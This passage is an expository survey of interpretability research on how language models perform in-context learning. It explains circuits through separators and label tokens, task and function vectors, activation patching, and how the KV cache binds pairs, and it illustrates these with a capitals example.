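3. At the last colon, which holds an encoding of the new review, attention heads look for label tokens with similar encodings and copy their labels.

The last two steps amount to an induction head that matches by meaning instead of by identical tokens.

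Much of the support for this circuit comes from comparing vectors. For each of 512 texts, Cho and colleagues listed the 64 texts with the most similar vectors at the separator, and the 64 most similar according to a separate model built to compare sentences. By chance, the two lists would share an eighth of their entries. The overlap was higher at the separator than at the other kinds of token tested, so the separator stores a good summary of the text. This comparison can't show whether any later position uses the summary.

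In a test of the merging step, a simple classifier trained on vectors from the separators could often identify the text's class from vectors at the label tokens, even when the label was wrong. So when a scathing review is labeled "positive", the vector at that label stores both the word "positive" and some information about the review's actual sentiment.

They also cut attention in all layers of Llama 3 8B, which was 68.6% accurate with four demonstrations.

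| What Cho and colleagues removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Attention from each demonstration's separator to its text | −30.6 |
| Attention from the last separator to the query's text | −28.4 |
| Attention from label tokens to the separators before them | −3.4 |
| Attention from the last separator to the label tokens | −10.2 |
| All demonstrations | −17.9 |

Cutting the same number of random connections lowered performance by at most 1.6 points. The targeted cuts therefore confirm that these connections have some effect, but the results fit the circuit only loosely. If label tokens got their information about the text mainly from the separators, cutting that connection should have lowered performance by far more than 3.4 points. Cutting the last separator off from the label tokens did less harm than removing the demonstrations, so some of the demonstrations' influence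 must take another route. Cho and colleagues accept this and suggest several bypasses. For example, the last separator could attend to earlier separators, where the model has already computed a prediction for an earlier review.

In the first row, where the separators could not attend to the texts, the model did much worse than with no demonstrations at all. Blocking this attention must therefore do harm beyond withholding the texts, perhaps because it leaves the separators with vectors unlike any the model normally produces.

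### Two circuits for the capitals

Changing only what a connection carries is a cleaner way to cut it than removing it. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) did this in Gemma 2, mainly in the 2-billion-parameter version. The five tasks were naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, capitalising a word, copying a word, and naming an athlete's sport. The prompts had three or ten demonstrations, with a tab between input and label and a line break after each pair.

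To cut the link from Lima to the final colon in our example, they would first run a corrupted prompt with random words in place of the countries and cities, but with the same separators and the same number of tokens in each place. They would then run the original prompt, replacing the key and value that the final colon gets from Lima with those from the same position in the corrupted run, in every layer and head. All other positions would still get Lima's original key and value. The replacements look like an ordinary entry in a list of pairs, but they were computed from the wrong words.

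Bakalova and colleagues then cut all links except a chosen few, to see which ones are sufficient. They began with a circuit that processes each demonstration separately:

- Paris attends to France, Tokyo to Japan, and Lima to Peru.
- The final colon attends to Paris, Tokyo, Lima and Kenya.

In this circuit, nothing about France or Paris can reach Tokyo. The final colon has to combine three independent readings of the task. A second circuit adds links between neighbours:

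- Japan attends to France, Peru to Japan, and Kenya to Peru.
- Tokyo attends to Paris, and Lima to Tokyo.

With ten demonstrations, the 2-billion-parameter model had these accuracies (in percent):

| Task | All links | Demonstrations separate | Neighbours linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Copying | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Athlete's sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Country's capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |
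| Capitalising | 99 | 55 | 94 |

Separate processing keeps at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on the first three tasks but less than 60% on the other two. Linking neighbours brings all five to at least 90%. For capitalising, the best circuit lets each label attend to all earlier labels and reaches 97%. With three demonstrations, as in our example, the capitals task rises from 40% to 79%, compared with 90% for the full model.

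The links between demonstrations mostly operate in the lower half of the network. The final position reads the labels mainly in the middle and upper layers. This fits the order Wang and colleagues had found.

Further replacements showed what the links between demonstrations carry. On the capitals task, replacing the countries in the links between inputs with other countries did not lower accuracy, but replacing them with random words did. So the information that this is a list of countries seems to pass from Peru to Kenya. The links between labels carry the same kind of information about outputs, for instance that they are capital cities, and sometimes information about the task itself. When Bakalova and colleagues removed the information about types, the model more often just copied a word from the prompt.

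How much the model needs these links also depends on its size. On the capitals task, separate processing gave 78% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 80% in the 27-billion-parameter one, against 90% and 89% for the full models. Most of the gap has closed. On capitalising it widened, with 16% and 34% for separate processing against 100% for the full models. It would therefore be wrong to take the dramatic result for capitals in the smallest model as a general rule. (Each accuracy comes from only 100 test queries, so differences of a few points mean little.)

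Where such links matter, the cache entry for Lima can contain information about the list that came from Paris and Tokyo. Deleting the "France: Paris" entries from a finished cache is then different from leaving that pair out of the prompt, because the pair has already influenced some of what the later entries contain.

### Swapping in other demonstrations

The most important result for the question of loss came when Bakalova and colleagues instead replaced what the final position reads at the label tokens with keys and values from another prompt for the same task. In our example, the final colon would read entries computed from "Italy: Rome; Egypt: Cairo; Cuba: Havana" instead of those for Paris, Tokyo and Lima. Accuracy didn't drop, even when the links between demonstrations carried information from different words than the links to the final position did.

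Using random words as replacements instead largely destroyed the model's ability to do the task, as did pairing real countries with the wrong capitals, such as France with London. So in four of the five tasks, the links from the labels carry the relation between input and output, and the particular words don't affect accuracy.

The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where more than 90% of the accuracy remained with wrong pairings, provided the inputs were still athletes and the labels still sports. This may partly explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels often do little harm. If the types of words are enough to identify the task, the model doesn't need the correct pairings.

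The swap does not show that the label positions have discarded the words and kept only an abstract task. The first-layer lookup described above could still distinguish the cache entries at Lima and Havana. The swap replaces one set of stored words with another, and the answer stays the same because it depends only on what the two sets have in common. Bakalova and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they expect a probe to find richer information, including the tokens.

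A perfect solver would also pass this test, because the capital of Kenya doesn't depend on whether the prompt mentioned Peru or Cuba. Ignoring the difference is therefore correct and isn't evidence of poor memory. If the prompt ended by asking which city stood next to Peru, the words would matter, and the same swap should produce a wrong answer in any model that reads the city from its label position. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a swap could make "Nairobi" somewhat less likely without changing whether the model's output is right.

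Bakalova and colleagues also swapped only the keys, or only the attention query vectors, on the links from the labels to the final position. Accuracy changed by at most four points in any task, and sometimes rose. The final position therefore doesn't seem to favour demonstrations that resemble the query. An induction head would favour them, and Cho and colleagues' third step requires this preference. The final position collects task information from the labels through heads that build a function vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) examines how the demonstrations' contributions to that vector combine.

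The swap does lower accuracy when the demonstrations are ambiguous. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and the past, so a pair like "put: put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. With seven such pairs among ten, the full model still got 95% right, but accuracy fell to 56% with separate processing, mostly because the model copied the query. Adding links between neighbours raised accuracy to 68%.

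Bakalova and colleagues then used a larger circuit with 90% accuracy and replaced only what the final position read at the three clear pairs, such as "notice: noticed". The new entries came from a prompt in which all ten pairs were clear. They were valid examples of the past tense, but accuracy fell to 46%. Replacing the entries at the seven ambiguous pairs made no significant difference.

The entries at the clear pairs normally seem to carry information about misleading pairs elsewhere in the prompt, which the model apparently needs to outweigh those pairs. So a label position can pass on more than which task to perform, such as forming the past tense. In a mixed prompt, the answer also depends on how a demonstration relates to the others.

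### When the answer is one of the labels

In classification, unlike in the capitals task, the answer is usually one of the labels already in the prompt, and invented labels can only come from the prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied this case in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts had up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones.

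They found that at each label token, the key holds the class of the sentence before the label, and the value holds the identity of the label. At the last arrow, heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored keys and copy the values of those that match.

Gao and Gao tested this with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Their score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the score by 2.87, which reduces the odds of the right label by a factor of about 18. In the eight heads that matched classes most sharply, the keys at the label tokens carried part of this effect and the values carried none. When Gao and Gao instead exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the keys carried none of the effect, and the values at the label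 tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the change in score.

Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the score by 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. As with the capitals, the particular input hardly matters once its class is the same, but the particular label matters because the model has to output it. Replacing the labels "foo" and "bar" with "quil" and "zorp" would still demonstrate the same classification, but it would change the correct answer.

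This probably also explains most of the disagreement about whether the model selects similar demonstrations. Every capital pair shows the same relation, so the model gains little by choosing among them. With "foo" and "bar", only sentences in the right class are followed by the right label, so a model that ignored the match would be guessing. The evidence for the matching keys is strongest in Qwen3-4B, though. In Llama 3.2 3B, changing a sentence's class moved the score by only 0.23.

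Gao and Gao also describe a trap in transplant experiments. In the earlier example, keys and values from a second prompt with language labels replace those of the three cities. If the experimenter replaces them in every layer and lets the model recompute everything else, the model must give the second prompt's answer, so the result doesn't show that the label tokens carry the task. The two prompts are identical everywhere else, so each remaining position attends to the same keys and values as in the second prompt and computes the same vectors.

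The same would happen in a network with random weights. A transplant becomes informative when it covers only some of the layers, only the keys or only the values, or only what a single position reads. Bakalova and colleagues use the last of these restrictions.

### Do the separators matter?

In Cho and colleagues' circuit, information from the text must pass through the separator to reach its label. Bakalova and colleagues found that Gemma 2 could largely do without this step. They cut all links to and from every separator except the last, where the answer begins. With ten demonstrations, scores fell by at most eight points on any task for the smallest model and at most five for the two larger models. The drop was larger with only one demonstration. On capitals, for instance, the smallest model fell from 80% to 62%.

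Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies remove a separator's contribution. Cho and colleagues set the attention to zero, which removes everything the separator could contribute, including the information that a separator is there. Bakalova and colleagues use corrupted prompts with the same separators in the same places, so their method preserves that information and removes only what depends on the words. Both results can be true if a separator mainly signals to later positions that the text is a list of inputs and labels. Wang and colleagues' results with compressed prompts fit this reading, since without the formatting vectors the model no longer reliably produced labels of any kind.

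The templates differ as well. Cho and colleagues put words such as "sentiment:" or "topic:" between the text and the label. These words name the property that matters, and the position right after them is a natural place to compute the sentiment of a whole sentence. Bakalova and colleagues used a bare tab after a word or a name, where there is much less to summarise. They caution that, because the templates differ, their result does not necessarily overturn the earlier one.

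Long inputs don't always seem to need a summary at the separator, though. In Gao and Gao's prompts, about twenty heads in the middle layers attend directly to the words of a sentence and write its class at the label token. A similar direct route would also explain why Cho and colleagues lost only 3.4 points when they cut the labels off from the separators.

The separators can still store information about the task. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for this information in Gemma 1 2B with sparse autoencoders, which break an internal vector down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. Their prompts contained pairs such as "hot → cold", with the arrow as the separator. Features that detect a completed example had 97% of their total activation on the labels, while features that make the model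 carry out the task had 90% of theirs on the arrows. Removing the detecting features made the executing features much weaker in most tasks.

Their figures pool all the arrows in a prompt, so they don't separate the last arrow from the earlier ones. The model predicts the next token at every position, and at each earlier arrow that token is a label. Representing the task there would help with that prediction, even if no later position reads the result. A probe could therefore find the task clearly stored at an earlier arrow even though cutting that arrow's links would barely affect the final answer.

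In the prompts with ambiguous verbs, the model did use information stored at the separators. With seven ambiguous pairs out of ten, cutting the separators' links lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%. The corrupted prompts again kept every tab and line break, so the separators here must have carried information that depended on the words.

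## How much of the demonstrations reaches the answer?

Everything the model has gathered from the three pairs has to pass through the residual stream at one position, the colon after Kenya. In Gemma 3 4B, the stream holds 2,560 numbers at each layer, while the cache for a 30-token prompt holds about two million. In 2023, two groups independently found that one such residual stream vector, taken from few-shot runs, can make a model do the task on a prompt without demonstrations. This suggested that in-context learning compresses the demonstrations into a single vector and works from that alone. That account is roughly right for simple tasks with one-word answers, but it fails when the model has to keep different pairs apart or do several things in turn.

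### One vector in place of the demonstrations

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, divided the model's work into two steps. The lower layers compute a task vector $\theta$ from the demonstrations $S$, and the upper layers apply it to the query $x$:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\ \theta(S))$$

Here $T$ is the whole model. An ordinary run mixes the two steps, because the lower layers can already attend to the query and the upper layers can still attend to the demonstrations. For the capitals, the procedure that separates them would go as follows:

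1. Run the model on the three pairs followed by a dummy query, such as "Egypt:".
2. Save the residual vector at the last colon after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Run the model on "Kenya:" alone, up to layer $L$.
4. Overwrite the vector at the colon with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish.

If the first prompt had ended with Kenya, the saved vector might already contain "Nairobi", in which case the transplant would copy an answer instead of a task. In the second run, neither the text nor the cache contains the demonstrations, so the upper layers can get information about the task only from $\theta$. They get Kenya by attending to its position.

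Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by trying different layers on a separate set of queries, and a layer near the middle worked best. This makes sense because if $L$ is too low, the task information from the pairs hasn't yet reached the colon. If it is too high, few layers are left to look up Kenya's capital, and the vector may already be turning into "Cairo".

On 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also injected a vector for one task into a prompt with demonstrations of another. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the injected vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So on these tasks,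 the vector mostly determines what the upper layers produce, even when conflicting demonstrations are available in the cache.

The experiment shows that the vector is enough to do the task, but the vector may contain more than the task requires. In Gemma 3 4B, a residual vector takes up about 75 times as many bytes as the prompt's tokens, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts that produced the same vector at the last position. Task vectors from different demonstrations of the same task form tight clusters but are not identical. Any compression would come from the upper layers using only a little of the vector.

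### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last position. They first recorded each head's output there over many prompts for the same task and took the mean, $\bar a$. Then they gave the model a prompt with shuffled labels, such as "France: Lima; Japan: Paris; Peru: Tokyo; Kenya:", and replaced the output of a single head with its mean from the correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

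$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged this score over tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, 10 in GPT-J and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These function-vector heads attend mostly to the label tokens. The sum of their mean outputs is the task's function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a$$

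A task vector is the entire residual vector from one prompt, and it replaces the existing vector at the colon. A function vector contains only the contribution of selected heads, averaged over many prompts, and the experimenter adds it to the existing vector. Averaging removes nearly everything specific to Paris, Tokyo or Lima, so the function vector's effect comes from the task rather than the individual examples.

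Much of the demonstrations' effect reaches the answer, but not all of it. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so their accuracies are shares of few-shot performance. On prompts without demonstrations, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the large Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. Results varied widely between tasks. In one comparison, accuracy was 83% for capitals and 20% for the past tense.

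Passing the capitals vector directly through the vocabulary matrix makes Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid the most likely tokens. To test whether function vectors encode more than a list of plausible outputs, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that matched only the 100 most likely tokens. These scored 58% on capitals but 5% on antonyms, where the real function vector scored 48%. So for some tasks at least, the vector must specify what to do with the query as well as what kind of word to produce.

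A function vector also contains traces of the prompt's format. Todd and colleagues' vectors still worked, though less well, in 20 templates other than the one they came from. However, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for the same concept from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found them nearly orthogonal. A vector from one format can therefore be useful in another without being the vector that the model would build there. (Whether function-vector heads or induction heads matter more for accuracy is a separate question, which Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied in 12 models.)

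### Adding up the pairs

Averaging over prompts can't show how the demonstrations in one prompt combine. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* therefore takes the function vector from a single prompt, by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at its last separator. To isolate the contribution of demonstration $i$, the researchers masked attention so that the last position could attend only to that demonstration and the query. This gave a smaller vector $v_i$ for each demonstration. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

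$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on the position in the list and is the same for all prompts in a batch. Across tasks, the fitted and real vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 and a mean $R^2$ of at least 0.875. The researchers also injected the fitted vectors into prompts without demonstrations, where they had most of the effect of the real ones. These results are mainly from Gemma 2 2B with three, five or ten demonstrations.

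Part of this follows from how attention works. Suppose a head gives total weight $A_i$ to pair $i$, and let $u_i$ be the average of the values in that pair, weighted by the head's attention within it. Leaving aside attention to the rest of the prompt, the head's output is exactly $\sum_i A_i u_i$. If the mask hides the other pairs, the softmax gives all the weight to pair $i$, and the output becomes $u_i$. So for one head with a fixed attention query vector, the output with all pairs visible must be a weighted sum of the outputs with each pair visible alone. But the weights vary across heads and prompts, so this does not explain the finding that one weight per position does almost as well.

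A small example shows what a sum loses. Let the first component of a vector stand for evidence that the task is to name capitals, and the second for evidence that it is to name languages. Give the three pairs weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, since later pairs often count for more. For the prompt "France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Peru: Spanish", the sum is

$$0.2\,(10, 0) + 0.3\,(10, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 10) = (5, 5).$$

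For "France: French; Japan: Japanese; Peru: Lima", it is

$$0.2\,(0, 10) + 0.3\,(0, 10) + 0.5\,(10, 0) = (5, 5).$$

The two prompts differ in every pair, but their sums are the same. A later layer that receives only $(5, 5)$ can detect that the evidence is evenly split, but not which countries were paired with a capital, or even how many were.

Real vectors have thousands of components, so an exact tie is very unlikely. Someone who knew the possible contributions of every pair could perhaps search for the combination that fits, much as SIPIT searches for tokens. The layers above the function-vector heads don't search this way. They would need a direction in the vector that still marks "Lima" as Peru's label, and the capitals task doesn't require the model to keep one.

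### Keys set the weights

In ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads mostly favour later pairs, whatever those pairs contain, but content matters when some pairs fit more than one task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* uses prompts with about two ambiguous pairs, such as "put: put", for each clear one. In ten-pair prompts for the past tense, the three clear pairs got 61% of the heads' attention to the demonstrations. When the researchers cut the attention between demonstrations, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an equal split would give.

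The difference could improve the function vector in two ways. Reading earlier pairs might change a pair's keys, and so the weight it gets, or it might change its values, and so what it contributes. To separate these effects, the researchers recorded attention query vectors, keys and values in an intact run and in a run where the demonstrations couldn't attend to one another, and then combined parts of both. Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy that the resulting function vector gives on prompts without demonstrations. The first argument is 1 if the attention query vectors and keys come from the intact run and 0 if they don't, and the second does the same for values. The share of the improvement due to attention query vectors and keys is

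$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[F(1,0) - F(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[F(1,1) - F(0,1)].$$

In a made-up example, accuracy is 40% with nothing from the intact run, 60% with only its attention query vectors and keys, 45% with only its values, and 70% with all three. Adding the queries and keys raises accuracy by 20 points without the values and by 25 points with them, so $\phi_{QK}$ is the average, 22.5 points. The values account for the other 7.5 points of the total gain. In the real experiments, $\phi_{QK}$ was usually larger than the values' contribution and more consistently positive. Values from the intact run sometimes helped and sometimes hurt performance.

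Another test replaced the keys of ambiguous pairs with keys from clear pairs in other prompts. Attention then stopped favoring the clear pairs and again depended mostly on position. This probably explains why accuracy collapsed when Bakalova and colleagues took the entries for the clear pairs from an entirely clear prompt. That prompt had no ambiguous pairs for them to stand out from, so their keys may have attracted too little attention.

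The last position gets some information about how the demonstrations relate to one another, in the form of weights. When the demonstrations conflict, the vector is weighted towards the informative ones, but it doesn't contain a list of them.

### A vector made just in time

If the model built one task representation and kept improving it, we should find that representation throughout the prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations in the form "Q: Germany A: Berlin", and they extracted vectors the same way as Hendel and colleagues.

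On 12 of 14 simple tasks, accuracy with the vector rose as demonstrations were added, roughly tracking few-shot accuracy, so the colon before the answer does combine evidence from many pairs. The exceptions were two counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got much better at these with more demonstrations, but vectors from 32-shot prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. Qwen3 models had trouble with the same two tasks.

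Li and colleagues then took the vector at each of the other formatting tokens (the letter Q, the colon after it, the line break and the letter A) and put it at the same token in a prompt without demonstrations. On most tasks, accuracy stayed near zero. Yet a linear probe on the same tokens identified which of the 14 tasks the prompt contained with almost perfect accuracy, compared with 7% for guessing. Some of this success may come from the vocabulary, since a prompt full of country names is easy to recognise, but the probe also did well on tasks that share their vocabulary.

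This is a clear case of a position storing information in a form that doesn't make the model do the task. The distinction between the two kinds of token isn't completely sharp, though. When Li and colleagues moved the vector from the colon after Q to the colon before the answer, it partly restored the task. The vector held some usable information, but it had little effect where the earlier test had put it.

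The pattern makes sense because the residual stream starts afresh at each token. A task vector at one answer colon doesn't carry over to the next, so the model has to rebuild it from the cache whenever it needs it. At the letter Q, the task doesn't help the model predict the next token, which is a colon.

The same thing happens within longer answers. When a prompt called for a different task on each word of a list, the vector from the answer colon supported only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas, just before the model needed them, but they didn't fully restore those tasks. A vector from the colon worked better for some longer answers that repeat one task or treat the list as a whole.

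### Compression in the middle layers

The best layer for a task vector is also the one where prompts for the same task look most alike. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured this by comparing how widely the last-position vectors of one task are spread with how far apart different tasks are. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$, the measure is

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'} \rVert^2},$$

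where $\bar h_t$ is the mean vector for task $t$ and $\mathrm{var}_t$ is the average squared distance from it. If both variances are 4 and the squared distance between the means is 16, the measure is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues summed it over all pairs of tasks, using letter tasks such as "next letter" and list tasks such as "last item".

The measure fell and then rose from the lowest layer to the highest in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder. It did the same in Mamba, which has no attention, but stayed flat in a model with random weights. Task vectors worked best at the layer where the measure was lowest, and the model's answer became readable from the residual stream above that layer. The upper layers therefore spread the vectors out again as they bring in the query.

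Jiang and colleagues also split each vector $h(K)$ from a prompt with $K$ demonstrations into three parts:

$$h(K) = \mu(\infty) + [\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)] + [h(K) - \mu(K)]$$

Here $\mu(K)$ is the task's mean vector with $K$ demonstrations, and $\mu(\infty)$ is the limit it approaches as $K$ grows. The first bracket is the error shared by all prompts with $K$ demonstrations. The second contains everything specific to one prompt, including its choice of demonstrations. In the most compressed layer, the size of the first and the variance of the second both shrank roughly in proportion to $1/K$.

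This is what one would expect if the vector averages separate contributions from each pair. The average of $K$ independent contributions, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2/K$. Changing one of three pairs moves the average by a third of the difference between the old contribution and the new one, while changing one of fifteen moves it by a fifteenth. Each pair's effect shrinks as the prompt gets longer, but it doesn't reach zero. A small variance makes prompts harder to tell apart, but it doesn't prove that the vector has lost the difference between them.

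The fading of these traces helps task performance. Mean vectors gave better accuracy than vectors from individual prompts, so details specific to one prompt mostly act as noise. Averaging also limits the effect of bad demonstrations. With up to 40% of the pairs wrong, the tasks remained distinguishable in the middle layers and few-shot accuracy barely dropped. A wrong pair did more damage near the end of the prompt, which is consistent with later pairs having larger weights.

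### What a single vector fails to do

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an injected task vector acts like one demonstration made by blending all the original ones. They derive this for a simplified transformer with linear attention that learns a matrix mapping inputs $x_i$ to outputs $y_i$. With the full prompt, a single layer estimates the matrix on the left. With only a task vector, it estimates the one on the right:

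$$\sum_i y_i x_i^\top \qquad\qquad \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

The left-hand formula multiplies each output by its own input before adding, so it preserves the pairings. The right-hand formula first adds up the outputs and the inputs separately, with weights $\beta_i$, and then multiplies the two sums. The result always has rank one, so it sends every input to a multiple of the same vector.

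Take a task that swaps upper and lower case, with the demonstrations "a → A" and "B → b". Write lower case as $(1,0)$ and upper case as $(0,1)$, and ignore which letter it is. With equal weights of 1, the two matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left matrix swaps lower case and upper case. The right matrix maps both to $(1,1)$, so its output can't distinguish them. Other weights don't help, since a rank-one matrix can swap $x$ and $y$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$, because both must lie on the same line.

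LLaMA 7B behaved as this predicts. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, it swapped the case correctly every time. With a task vector, it was right 55% of the time, and its errors were usually the right letter in the wrong case. Separate vectors for each direction had scored 91% and 99%. Tasks that mix singular-to-plural with plural-to-singular, or English-to-French with French-to-English, also lost much of their accuracy. Copying lost very little, and antonyms lost only ten points. Dong and colleagues treat copying as the case $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$, though the analogy is loose for antonyms.

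The proof doesn't carry over to real models, whose MLPs could in principle decode an instruction like "change the case" from one vector and apply it in either direction. How well a vector works also depends on how it is obtained. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector directly on labelled examples without changing the model's weights. When they added it in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it matched or beat prompts with eight demonstrations on average over seven datasets. Vectors extracted from few-shot runs did worse at every layer, so part of the gap between vectors and prompts comes from poor extraction. But the trained vector was fitted to a training set rather than to eight pairs in a prompt. The result therefore shows how much one vector can hold, which may be more than the model normally stores there.

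Most of the tasks so far have one-word answers, which suits a single vector. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built 3,096 more varied tasks and tested them on Llama 3 8B, with another language model grading the answers. The vector worked well for some tasks, such as turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", but did almost nothing for others. Asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model labelled each item when given seven demonstrations, but repeated the three words in different orders when given the vector. On average, the vector was better at producing the right kind of answer than the correct one.

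Tikhonov and colleagues then had the model turn descriptions of cars into short records with three fields. They compared the usual vector, taken from the arrow before the answer, with a series of vectors taken from matching positions inside the last demonstration's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token.

| Token to predict | No vector | One vector from the arrow | Vectors from matching positions |
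|---|---|---|---|
| The field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had practically no effect. The field names are weak evidence for separate subtasks, because they are the same in every record, and a vector from just before "color" may contain only that word. The values are stronger evidence, because a vector taken just before "green" in the demonstration helped the model write "red" for a red car. That vector must have carried something like "now give the colour".

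Models that process images can also need more than one vector. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) tested a trained "context vector" on two sets of questions about pictures and found that it made models rank the right answer above the other possible answers more often. But with this vector alone, the models produced the right answer for only 0.3% and 10.5% of the prompts on the two sets, because the most likely next token usually wasn't an answer. They needed a second trained vector to give their answer. The compact vectors also don't appear under all conditions. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on regression problems and found vectors that beat guessing but did worse than the full prompt. In the deeper networks, the task information seemed to be spread over several layers.

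### What the last position leaves in the cache

In the capitals example, the model needs the relation between the countries and the cities to answer at the colon after Kenya. The activation at that colon holds only faint traces of the particular countries, and because attention sums over the demonstrations, it is hard to tell which city belonged to which country. The cache still holds separate entries for the countries and cities. The model can attend to those entries again in an ordinary few-shot run, but not when it is given only a transplanted vector.

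One advantage of the cache is that each layer can read the demonstrations again, with an attention query vector that by then reflects the new input. The matching heads that Gao and Gao found depend on this. With their labels "foo" and "bar", a vector computed before the model has seen the new sentence would have to carry both labels and the class that goes with each. Two labels might well fit, but a hundred blended into one vector would probably be much harder to keep apart, while the cache would just have more entries.

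Other positions can also use the cache. Kenya's entries can contain information from the earlier countries, whereas a transplant at the colon leaves those entries as they would be in a prompt without demonstrations. When the answer has several parts, the model can draw on the demonstrations again at each new token, which the fields of the car records seem to require.

The full prompt doesn't always give the most accurate answers, however. Todd and colleagues tested a task in which the model had to name the capital of the last country in a list. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J got 32% right. They then took the function vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the first country's capital and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With this combined vector and no demonstrations, the model got 60% right. Having every pair in the cache helps little if the model doesn't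 work out the task from them.

A model needs more than a function vector to answer questions about the pairs themselves. Suppose the demonstrations include the false pair "Peru: Oslo" and the model is asked which label Peru was given. With only a function vector for capitals, it could at best answer Lima, the real capital. To answer Oslo, it needs a head that gives most of its attention to the cache entry for Oslo.

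## Does the cache hold information that the model does not retrieve unaided?

An attention head can find Peru's false label, Oslo, among the other cities in the prompt only if something in the cache links Oslo to Peru. Research on such links, mostly with prompts about people and boxes, has found that models do much of the processing only after the question appears. Two studies from 2026 examine what the cache holds before then. In one, a little training lets a model retrieve values that it otherwise almost never outputs. In the other, the cache entries for the tokens after a fact affect the answer far more than the entries for the fact itself.

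### How the cache links a city to its country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts saying that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. The prompt then asks which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model attaches the same tag to both members of a pair. The vector for country $a$ in pair $k$ is then a sum,

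$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ is the tag. A similar sum describes the names. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 prompts. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand should swap the two tags. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy under the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' tags as well restored it to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. All other tokens in the description kept their original vectors, so these changes amount to editing particular cache entries.

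The model therefore writes the tags as it reads the pairs and compares them when it reaches the question. In a few-shot prompt, Peru and Oslo could both carry the tag of the third pair. But such tags may work less well in a long list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, found that lookup by position is reliable for the first and last items but becomes imprecise in the middle, where models also need other signals.

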